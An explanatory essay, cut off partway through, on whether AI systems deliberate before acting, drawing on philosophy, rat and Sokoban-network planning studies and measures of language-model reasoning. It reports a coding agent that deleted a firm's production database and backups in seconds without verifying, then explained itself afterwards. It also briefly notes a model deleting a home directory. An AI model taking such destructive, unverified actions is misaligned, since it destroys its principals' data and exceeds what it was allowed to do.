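# Whether AI systems deliberate: pausing, weighing and hesitation before consequential actions

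## What deliberation is and how a language model comes to act

Deliberation is the process by which an agent works out what to do when more than one course of action is open to it. Philosophers have written about deliberation in people since Aristotle, and researchers now look for it in animals and machines. Many language models, which are programs that produce text a fragment at a time, now run commands and change files as well as answer questions. Before they act, they often write long passages in which they appear to weigh their options. Whether those passages function as deliberation is an empirical question, but answering it first requires a definition of deliberation.

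Suppose a company asks an agent (a language model that can operate tools) to clean up a server that is running out of disk space. The agent finds a large directory that no running program seems to use. It writes three paragraphs about the directory, then the word "wait", then two options: delete the directory now, or archive it and ask the owner. Then it deletes the directory. In another run from the same starting point, it writes nearly the same text but leaves the directory alone. Both logs contain a pause, some reasons and an outcome. What would have to be true of the text before the outcome for it to be deliberation?

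In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. The agent did this on April 24 with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, said it took nine seconds.

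### A working definition

A process is deliberation, in the functional sense, if it meets five conditions:

1. It represents several options, that is, at least two things the agent could do.
2. It evaluates each option against considerations: a goal, a cost, a rule, a promise.
3. The evaluation can change which option the agent prefers.
4. The process lasts while the preference is unsettled.
5. Its result governs the action.

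In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that people deliberate only about things that are in their power and open to doubt. A Spartan does not deliberate about how the Scythians should govern themselves, and nobody deliberates about how to write the letters of the alphabet. People do deliberate about medical treatment, money and navigation, where the outcome is uncertain. They take the goal as given (a doctor does not ask whether to heal) and look for ways to achieve it. If several would work, they ask which is easiest and best. Deliberation has to end somewhere, he thought, and it ends when the person reaches something they can do or runs into an impossibility.

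He also treated questions of particular fact, such as whether this thing is bread, as matters for perception rather than deliberation. Similarly, an agent that stops to check which programs use the directory on the server is gathering information. This takes time and is often sensible, but the agent starts deliberating only when the known facts still leave the choice open.

Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, discusses a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which deliberation can change an agent's preferences. In the model, the agent's current set of motivating reasons determines how the agent ranks the alternatives, and that ranking determines the choice. Deliberation can change the ranking, and therefore the choice, by changing the set of reasons. Shepherd's example is Dave, who is choosing milk at the store and likes whole milk but wants to lose weight. If Dave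 remembers promising his wife that he would stop buying whole milk, this new reason may change his preference.

The definition requires only that deliberation can change the choice. Dave may think the matter over honestly and still buy the carton he favoured when he walked in, so an unchanged preference does not prove that he did not deliberate. The question is whether he would have chosen differently had the considerations come out differently. A log of what happened once is rarely enough to show this, so an experimenter usually has to interfere with the process.

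Shepherd also imagines a system that calls up and combines representations at random. It might produce several options and switch between them for a long time. Shepherd groups this with mind-wandering, because deliberation is driven by a goal and responds to uncertainty about what to do. Switching between options, which even a random process can do, therefore doesn't amount to weighing them.

Deliberation does not always govern action. A person can judge one course best and then take another, which philosophers call *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Language model agents can show something loosely comparable. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents moving through grid worlds described in text, attributes some failures to how the agents translated available information into action, not to a lack of information.

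Whether any conscious experience accompanies such a process is a separate question, and none of the five conditions depends on the answer.

### Four test cases

A thermostat may pause before switching the heating on because its maker built in a delay to stop it from flickering on and off. But it only compares one reading with one threshold and follows a fixed rule. It doesn't represent leaving the heating off as an alternative, so it has nothing to evaluate. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook classification of agents, call such a system a simple reflex agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) contrasts it with an agent that models the world, compares the consequences of its alternatives and selects among them.

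A chess engine largely meets these conditions. It lists legal moves, examines the positions that could follow each one, scores those positions, and often replaces its top-ranked move when a deeper search uncovers a problem, before playing the move that ends up ranked highest. The condition about duration fits less well, because an engine with a fixed time budget keeps searching long after its best move has stopped changing. Only engines that allot more time when the best move is unstable clearly meet that condition. An engine's goal of winning is fixed, but this doesn't rule out deliberation, since Aristotle's doctor also deliberates without questioning whether to heal. On the functional definition, a good engine deliberates about its moves. Readers who find that too broad probably want the word to include something about experience or about choosing one's own ends.

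An expert who acts from habit does not deliberate, and that is not a fault. An experienced driver brakes when a ball rolls into the road because a child may follow it, but she does not compare options first. There is a general argument that much of what people do must work this way. Deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, each deliberation would require an earlier one, without end. So people must be able to think and act for reasons without deliberating. Deliberation is valuable in hard cases, but it is not the source of all rational action. An AI agent that immediately declines to delete a production database may be responding well to the relevant considerations, even though its speed suggests it did not deliberate.

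The last case is a person who decides first and then drafts reasons. For example, a manager who has already picked a candidate might write a memo setting out the strengths of all three applicants. The memo represents several options and assesses each, and a colleague could not tell it from the notes of a manager who was still making up her mind, but it has no influence on the choice. The case is not always clear-cut, though. If a serious problem in the favourite's references would have changed her mind, then drafting the memo was a check on the decision, and she was still deliberating to some extent. If she would have explained the problem away, she was not deliberating, even though the memo could be the same in both cases.

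This is the hardest of the four to rule out for a language model because of how such a model produces text.

### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far (the user's request, earlier replies, the contents of files) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers and hands the result to the next. One trip through the stack is a forward pass. At the end the model has computed a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

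$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process with another forward pass on the longer text.

Temperature changes how often a model produces each token without changing the tokens' logits. Suppose the choice on the server came down to a single token, "delete" or "keep", with logits of 2.0 and 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the model would produce "delete" about 60% of the time and "keep" about 40%. At 0.5 the split would be 69 to 31, and at 2 it would be 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "delete" approaches 100%.

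A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer or action. Each token becomes input to later passes, so the trace can influence what the model writes or does next. Because each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, writing more tokens also gives a standard model more steps of computation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* transplanted the opening stretch of reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act. The action followed the transplanted reasoning, so a trace can determine which action the model takes. But the model has processed the whole request before it writes the first word of the trace, and the outcome may already be largely fixed at that point.

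A language model acts by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. In *Sophia* (2025), a framework for long-running agents, for example, the model produces a textual response and a parser converts it into a command that a machine can execute. The model can't run the command itself, so the surrounding software, or harness, runs it and feeds the result back as new tokens. The harness may also cap the length of the reasoning, withhold certain tools or hold a command until a person approves it. In the server case, then, the action becomes irreversible when the harness passes on the command, and the model and the harness each control part of the time before that.

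### Activations, probes and steering

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute on the way to the logits. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can record them at any layer and any token, including tokens before the reasoning starts.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a fact such as the model's next action. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, then tested it on the 30% of the data held out from training. The probe could predict the action at most layers and token positions.

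Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random run in which the model called the tool than to a random run in which it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is more informative than accuracy when one outcome is rare. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must either intervene or hold back, and only about 13% of its test cases offered an occasion to intervene. A rule of never intervening would be right about 87% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

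*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a probe on Olmo3-7B-Think's activations at the first token predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with an AUROC of 0.949. A control classifier given only the text scored 0.500. The control is needed because a probe may otherwise get its score from something trivial in the wording.

Even with good controls, a probe shows only that information about the coming action is present in the model's activations. Steering tests whether the model uses that information. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compared its results with those from steering in an unrelated, orthogonal direction. Probing and steering can give different results. In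 that study, probes on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 0.9 on one set of questions before the model had done any reasoning, but steering hardly changed the answers.

### What else could produce the pause

With this machinery in view, the three paragraphs and the "wait" on the server have several possible sources other than deliberation.

Sampling noise is the simplest explanation for why a model acts in one run and holds off in another. If the model gives "delete" a 60% probability and "keep" 40%, some runs will delete and others won't, and the runs may differ only in which word was drawn. A "wait" may also have been drawn by chance and then changed the text that followed. Experimenters can't rule this out from a single log, so they repeat the same situation many times and compare the spread of outcomes.

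Long traces may also be a habit from training, since developers can reward a model in ways that favour length whether or not the extra text helps. One way to check is to hold length fixed and vary the content. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined models that acted against their own moral judgement when a scenario offered an incentive. In one group of runs, the models had 512 tokens to think about what was at stake. In another, they had the same budget to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. Thinking about the stakes moved the choice further back toward the model's own judgement than restatement did, in both models that showed a gap between judgement and action. This is decent evidence that the content had an effect that length alone did not. It does not show that the models fully weighed their options, because on one of them, OLMo-3, merely naming the moral norm accounted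 for about a third of the effect (with an interval of 0.18 to 0.64), and OLMo-3's reasoning broke off when the budget ran out.

Product settings can also affect the record. A harness that requires confirmation before a deletion will put a pause in the log even if the model did not hesitate. Railway's interface required no confirmation, according to Crane's post, quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). If it had required someone to type DELETE, the record would have contained a pause caused by a web form. Settings can also change which model is acting. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that an automatic safety measure had switched the model to Opus 4.8 before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed to the deletion.

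Finally, the text may explain a decision that the model had already reached, like the manager's memo. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report that when steering reversed a model's decision about using a tool, the reasoning often went on to justify the reversal. In the PocketOS case, the explanation certainly came after the action. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, recounts that Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data and published its answer, which was that it had guessed and had not verified. The model produced that answer in new forward passes, over a record that now included the deletion and Crane's question. Someone with a log could check part of the answer, such as whether the agent had consulted Railway's documentation before the call. But "guessed" is a claim about what led to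 the deletion, and a model trained on human text could write it whatever the cause had been.

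## Pauses known to be planning, in rats and trained game-players

Rats and small game-playing networks cannot explain their choices, so researchers who want to know what a pause is for have to find out by experiment. In a few cases they have gone a long way towards showing that the pause is planning, meaning that the animal or program is working out where its next several moves would lead. Complete evidence of this kind has four parts:

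1. The pause occurs where planning would help.
2. Extra computation from another source replaces the pause.
3. Researchers can read a plan inside the system.
4. Altering the plan alters the action.

A system that pauses in hard situations may just be confused, since confusion would slow it down in the same places. If the pause disappears when an experimenter supplies thinking time, the pause was probably providing thinking time, but this doesn't show what the system used the time for. Finding a plan in the system with a probe helps answer that. But the system may not use everything a probe can read, so researchers also have to change the plan and see whether the action changes too.

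### Rats at a junction

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head towards one arm and then the other before running. At other times, as Redish (2016) notes in *Vicarious trial and error*, it goes ahead as if it had already decided. Robert Yerkes described the head movements in early work, and Karl Muenzinger later named them vicarious trial and error (VTE). The name reflects the hypothesis that the rat imagines taking each route instead of physically trying it.

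VTE comes and goes with learning. *The hippocampus and exploration* sets out three phases that the psychologist Edward Tolman described. At first the rat samples the options at random and shows no VTE. Then VTE becomes frequent while performance improves. Once performance reaches its ceiling, VTE stops. Within a single session the decline can be quick. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* used a score that combines pausing and head-turning, and found more VTE in eight of the first ten laps than in laps after the fiftieth. VTE also returns when a habit stops working. Steiner and Redish switched the arm of a T-shaped maze that held the reward, and VTE reappeared along with the switch, according to *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony*. (Rats and people also take longer over close choices, as *Vicarious Trial-and-Error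 Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports.)

We would expect this timing if the rat were searching through possible futures, but other explanations have been proposed. Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012) list two older theories, that VTE is a way of exploring and that it helps resolve a conflict between options. VTE may also require little cognition. Matsuda, Hubert and Ikegami (2014), in *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism*, built robot models to see whether VTE could emerge from the interaction between a body and its surroundings. Their robots produced several patterns of VTE, including one frequent early in learning and rarer later.

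The stronger evidence comes from the hippocampus, a brain region that contains place cells. A place cell fires mostly when the animal is in one spot, so researchers can estimate where the animal is by recording many place cells at once. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this with rats at a decision point. The estimated position swept ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other, before the rat chose. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found activity that alternated between two upcoming paths at eight cycles a second.

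Researchers can read the options, but these may not determine the rat's choice. The alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the decision point, yet it did not appear to control directly which path they took, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*. Kay and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus might produce options for other brain areas to evaluate. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that slower firing patterns predicted the rat's choice well above chance while it was still on the stretch of maze that both routes share, which suggests that the rat may already be leaning one way.

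Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, studied how damage to the hippocampus affects VTE in rats. They trained rats to find food in one of four boxes and moved the food between blocks of trials. They then injected a toxin into the hippocampus of six rats and gave five others sham surgery. The injected rats lost an average of about 60% of the cells in the hippocampal layers, and they chose less accurately. Their overall rate of VTE did not change, but it no longer differed significantly before and after they found the food, whereas the sham group showed more VTE before finding it. In a task where the rats only had to tell a black curtain from a white one, the damage affected neither accuracy nor VTE.

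This ties some VTE to the hippocampus when the problem is spatial, and shows that a rat can look both ways without getting the usual benefit. But the groups were small, and the contrast in timing rests on a separate test within each group. A lesion is also imprecise, because it damages memory of the maze as well as any planning over it. In *Disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex alters hippocampal sequences during deliberative decision making*, Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019) interfered more selectively, using engineered receptors to disrupt a different area, at the front of the brain. This changed the sequences in the hippocampus, which supports the idea that the two areas work together. But none of these experiments pushed a sweep down the left arm and then checked whether the rat went left, or gave a rat extra computation to see whether it stopped looking back and forth. For rats, the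 evidence on timing and on readable options is good, the evidence from altering the process is indirect, and the substitution test is missing.

### A network that paces

Experimenters can do both to an artificial network. The best-studied network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one move to the next. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers that run three times before every move. The training was model-free, meaning that the network learned from rewards and nobody gave it the rules of the game or a search procedure like a chess engine's. It still solved more levels when it got extra steps at the start, and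 Guez and colleagues concluded that it planned internally.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of network and noticed that it sometimes paced, walking the player in a loop without touching a box. Pacing achieves nothing on the board, and every step reduces the reward (by 0.1 in their setup and 0.01 in the original), so training should have removed it unless it had some benefit. They hypothesized that pacing gives the network time to compute. They counted 13,702 loops on levels of medium difficulty, and most began within the first five steps.

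The main test went like this:

1. At the start of a level, the experimenters show the network the same picture six times and discard the move it selects each time. Its internal state keeps updating while the board stays still. They call these thinking steps.
2. They let it play, and count the loops it makes in its first five moves.
3. They compare this count with the count when play begins at once.

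Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early loops and raised the success rate by 4.7%, although success fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain was larger on harder levels. On levels that the network solved only with the extra time, without it the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In a second version of the test, the experimenters waited until the network was about to walk a loop, then gave it as many thinking steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the loop for at least 30 steps, the median length of a whole solution on the training levels.

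Another possible explanation is that a network wanders when it has no settled plan. Giving it time to settle would then stop the wandering even if the wandering had never been useful. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that had an extra action, doing nothing, which was penalized less than moving. If the loops were a way of waiting, the network should now wait on the spot. As the penalty for doing nothing fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the network used this action more often, and the total number of steps it spent looping or waiting stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training rewards the delay itself. One weakness is that the share of levels solved went from 70% to 60% across these versions, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as similar performance.

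They also read the network's plan by training a linear probe to predict, for each square, which way a box on that square would next move. The probe scored 86.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed moves and false alarms, and it predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Its score was 51% where a loop began, against 68% at matched moments outside loops, so the network tended to pace when its plan was poor. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, against 0.60 elsewhere. The two distributions overlap, and some loops were probably accidents.

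To alter the plan, the researchers changed the network's activations $h$ at a square by the smallest amount that would bring the probe's output for a chosen direction up to a target $\alpha$. If $p$ is the list of the probe's weights for that direction, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

The intervention leaves the output unchanged if it is already high enough, and sets the outputs for the other directions to zero. The box then moved the chosen way in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would obviously have jammed the box, which the network avoided. In a test that tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without jamming the box, the figure was 82.5%. A similar probe for the direction the player would walk scored 72.3% as a predictor, but intervening on it changed the player's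 move only 7.1% of the time. So the network contained readable information about both its own route and the boxes' routes, but it relied mainly on the boxes' routes to choose its moves.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also found plans of this kind and altered them, on 200 handmade levels. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but when it was given levels with five or six, its internal plans connected the boxes to targets by the end of the first six steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Certain channels of the network's internal state each stand for a direction, and high activity at a square in one of these channels means that the network will push a box there in that direction. The connections between channels encode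 how each action changes position. They extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values mark the obstacles.

The Sokoban network therefore has all four parts, and no other case here that learned to pause by itself comes close to having them all. Whether it deliberates is less certain, because Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds rival plans at the same time and picks the one with the highest value. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one, though they report low confidence in this negative result. In one level the network first planned to push a box down and to the right, and later revised the route. That looks more like repairing a single plan than choosing among several. The rats are roughly the opposite, because their hippocampus seems to supply several options without a visible choice among them.

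### Human thinking times

People also pause before acting. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) tested whether they do so when planning would help. They had 94 people play an online maze game on a four-by-four grid. In each 20-second round, players first had to find a hidden goal, then return to it as often as they could from random squares where the game placed them. Thinking left them less time to score. The researchers estimated thinking time by subtracting each person's ordinary reaction delay, which they measured in rounds where the game displayed the best path. People thought longer when far from the goal and before the first move of each trip.

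Jensen and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the same task. At every step it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of game time, or run a rollout, a simulation of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. The network then received the simulated moves as input, along with a prediction of whether they reached the goal. A rollout was therefore worthwhile if it saved more than about a third of a move on average. The researchers built in the ability to simulate, but the network had to learn when to use it. After training, about 30% of its steps were rollouts, and like the people, it ran more of them when it was far from the goal and early in a trip.

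In the network, the evidence for planning is very strong. When the researchers forced it to run rollouts before a trip, it reached the goal in fewer moves, and the benefit kept growing up to at least 15 rollouts. Most of the benefit disappeared when they let the rollouts run but withheld the results from the network, so it came more from the content of the simulation than from the extra processing. The network also did worse when they forbade rollouts, or kept the number the same but shuffled their timing. After simulating a path, the network was more likely to take its first step if the path reached the goal and less likely if it missed. To check that the simulation caused this, the researchers held the network's history fixed and drew rollouts until they had one of the kind they wanted.

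The link to people is much weaker. The researchers made the network follow each player's actual moves and compared its probability of running a rollout with that player's thinking time. The correlation was 0.186, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.272. After the researchers controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070. This was still above chance, so the network captures a little about human pauses beyond the tendency to think longer when the goal is farther away. The experiment recorded only people's behavior, so the researchers could not observe or alter any plans the players made.

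Brain recordings fill part of this gap. In Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, people's brains rapidly replayed possible future paths before a choice, and the replay was stronger when planning was more useful. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats in a changing maze. While the rats stood still, their hippocampus replayed paths that mostly respected the walls and favoured the goal. If a replayed path reached the goal, the rat was more likely to set off along it. The replay may have changed the rat's decision, or it may have reflected a decision the rat had already made. The length of the pause doesn't settle this, because it was unrelated to the distance ahead, perhaps because the rats had to eat and then wait for the next reward anyway. Jensen and colleagues predict that replay has a causal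 effect on behaviour, but this has been hard to test because an animal's intentions and history also shape what it replays.

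## Measuring a pause in a language model

Jensen and colleagues could time people in milliseconds, and Taufeeque and colleagues could count a network's idle moves. A language model is harder to time because it can't linger over a token. Whether the next token is a comma or part of a command that deletes a database, the model computes it in one forward pass through the same number of layers. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, describe the arrangement this way: after K tokens, each layer works on K lists of numbers, one for each token so far, and the next token comes out of those. The cost creeps up as the text grows, but it doesn't depend on how hard the decision is. (Some experimental designs stop partway through the layers on easy tokens, so this holds only for the standard kind of model.)

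To do more computation on a decision, a standard model must therefore produce more tokens or complete more rounds of tool use before it acts. The Sokoban network similarly gained computation by pacing.

In the server example, an observer could measure the pause before the deletion in four ways:

| Measure | In the server case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock delay | Seconds between the directory listing and the delete command | Hardware, traffic and serving software can change it when the text is identical |
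| Reasoning tokens | Tokens the agent writes in between | Weighing, repetition and padding all count the same |
| Extra steps | Look-ups, tests or questions to the owner in between | The agent may only be collecting facts, or the harness may require the step |
| Settling layer | The layer after which "delete" stays the favoured next token | It covers the computation of one token, and the pass takes equally long whatever the layer |

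### Clock time

The delay can differ between two runs even when the agent writes exactly the same text in both. If the servers are busy, the request waits in a queue. Servers also process requests from many users together in batches, and each request may advance more slowly when the batch is large.

Speculative decoding is harder to spot because its effect depends on the text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the draft in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With a five-token draft, one pass yields six tokens if the large model accepts them all, but only one if it rejects the first. Text therefore arrives faster when it is predictable. Someone watching the output might mistake a slowdown at an odd file name for hesitation, when it happened because the large model rejected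 the small model's draft tokens.

Delay is also not proportional to token count when a model works on several attempts in parallel. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one attempt with full reasoning against several attempts that skipped the reasoning. On MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, the short attempts did slightly better (36.4% against 34.8%). They used 3.9 times fewer tokens in total, and the delay was 6.5 times shorter.

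Clock time can still reveal large differences. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed several models on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. GPT-4o took a median of 0.2 seconds whether it was right or wrong, roughly as expected of a model that answers directly. The reasoning model o3 took 2.0 seconds when right and 2.5 when wrong, probably because it wrote longer traces for the questions it missed. But a busy server could also cause a half-second difference, so many repetitions are needed to tell whether the difference comes from the model.

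### Extra steps

Searching for information can lengthen the delay far more than reasoning does. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* compared direct answers with answers from a procedure that searched for relevant material in several steps. The average response time rose from 54 seconds to 324 with the search procedure. The researchers chose this procedure, so the longer delay is not evidence that the models were unsure.

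Even when an agent chooses its own look-ups, the number of steps combines finding out facts with deciding what to do, which Aristotle treated separately. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and a range of models a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion from it. Extended reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions. A step count would not have shown this improvement, because it would have measured only how much evidence each person or model gathered.

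### Effort settings, budgets and routing

The length of a trace also depends on how much reasoning the customer chooses to pay for. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, summarises the controls that developers offer. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from "none" to "max". Lower levels favour speed and use fewer tokens, and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. Google's Gemini accepts a thinking level, and the lowest one minimises delay and cost. Open-weight models have similar settings and often default to the highest.

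Earlier controls were often thinking budgets, which limit the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. Google offered one for Gemini 2.5. According to Laurent's industry overview, *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (2026), Anthropic's version is now a legacy option on its newest models, and an adaptive effort setting is replacing it. An effort setting gives the model more control over how much it reasons, which makes the reasoning trace a little more informative about the problem but harder to compare across models.

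Routing also complicates comparisons of trace length. OpenAI built GPT-5 to send each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how complex the request is and which tools it needs. Two similar requests can get traces of very different lengths because different models handled them.

The effort setting can have a much larger effect on how much a model reasons than the decision itself. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* studied how nudges such as a preselected option influence the choices of AI agents. GPT-5 used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per decision step at low effort. When there was a preselected option, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost over 100 times as much. The preselected option also affected cost. At the same effort level, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with it as without it. The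 study suggests that the model may have used the extra tokens to evaluate the nudge.

In other models, the effort setting has little effect on the length of the reasoning. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six kinds of reasoning problem at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the average reasoning trace was about the same length at all three levels, and on longer problems the differences were modest. They concluded that the setting caps how much the model may write, while training determines how much it writes on each problem. So a model logged as running at "high effort" may not have thought for longer.

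### Whether length follows difficulty

The number of reasoning tokens is informative when the model and settings are held fixed. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Of the seven kinds of problem in the published study, arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. Both people and models needed the most for ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

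Hu and Wang give the figures for DeepSeek-R1, the main model in the study. Within a single kind of problem, the correlation between the length of its traces and human response times averaged 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Across kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, though this is based on only seven data points. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that de Varda and colleagues also found the pattern in five other open models, and extends it to problems about finding the best explanation for some observations.

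Most of these problems have a right answer, but an agent's choice may not. *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation* (Davidson, 2025) comes closer to that case. The length of the reasoning in three leading models predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. People took longer and models wrote more when the important variables were held constant, which presumably left less to base a decision on.

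Critics question what the match between trace lengths and human response times means. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues found that raising the effort level of gpt-oss-120b hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long traces even for 2 + 2. They suspected a learned habit of verbosity. Hu and Wang responded by comparing easier sums with harder ones, such as sums without and with carrying. The harder sums got longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons, though this is closer to 16 independent comparisons because the traces were so similar across effort levels. People took longer over carrying when the sums were in digits but not reliably when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b's trace lengths followed the same pattern, which a general habit of verbosity wouldn't explain. Hu and Wang also report that the match with human times was stable across effort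 levels, but this is weaker evidence because changing the effort level had hardly changed the traces.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the link in a model whose training they controlled completely. They generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, all with the same algorithm, and solved each one with A\*, a standard search procedure that logs every square it examines. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch to write out the log and then the path through the maze. The number of operations A\* needs to solve a maze is an exact measure of the maze's difficulty.

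On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces roughly followed the length of the real A\* logs. Palod and colleagues then gave it 100 grids with no walls, and it solved five. On some of the others, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a path. On mazes from a sufficiently different generator, the link between length and difficulty disappeared. The researchers concluded that the length of a trace depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it takes to solve.

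This shows that a model can produce traces whose length looks like effort on familiar problems but means very little on others. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial reasoning models. Palod and colleagues trained their model only to imitate logs, whereas DeepSeek-R1 also learned by reinforcement, trying solutions and receiving rewards for correct answers. That difference seems to matter. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which a reasoning model had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for models trained to imitate its traces. Token count is probably a better guide to difficulty in models that learned by reinforcement, on problems like those they trained on, which may not include an agent's decision to delete a directory.

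A model that solves two unrelated problems together should use about as much effort as it would solving them separately. Researchers tested ten reasoning models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems, and none did, according to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*.

### Long traces and failed attempts

The evidence mostly suggests that a longer trace on the same problem is not a more careful one. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models needed more tokens for harder questions, but that their shorter attempts at any given question were more often right. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model's accuracy on several competition problems rose with the length of its reasoning up to a point, then fell.

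Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with models by reanalysing data that de Varda and colleagues had released. On the ARC puzzles, the models' reasoning traces were somewhat longer on problems that took people longer (correlations of 0.16 to 0.30). But people who solved a given puzzle had spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Some people seem to have given up early, since the quickest quarter of human failures involved a median of only 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Each model tried each problem only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated runs of one model. On a set of relational reasoning problems, by contrast, the models' successful traces were longer or shorter than their failed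 ones depending on how Wang fitted the data. The failed traces on those problems contained more repetition than successful ones of similar length.

If the server agent writes three paragraphs in one run and ten in another, it may have written more in the second because it was stuck, rather than because it weighed the deletion more thoroughly.

### How training can reward length

Models may write long traces partly because of an unintended effect of the training formula. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer while DeepSeek was training it, and many people took this as a sign that the model, a forerunner of R1, was learning to reflect. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced some of the growth to the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

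GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question.
2. A checker gives each response a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
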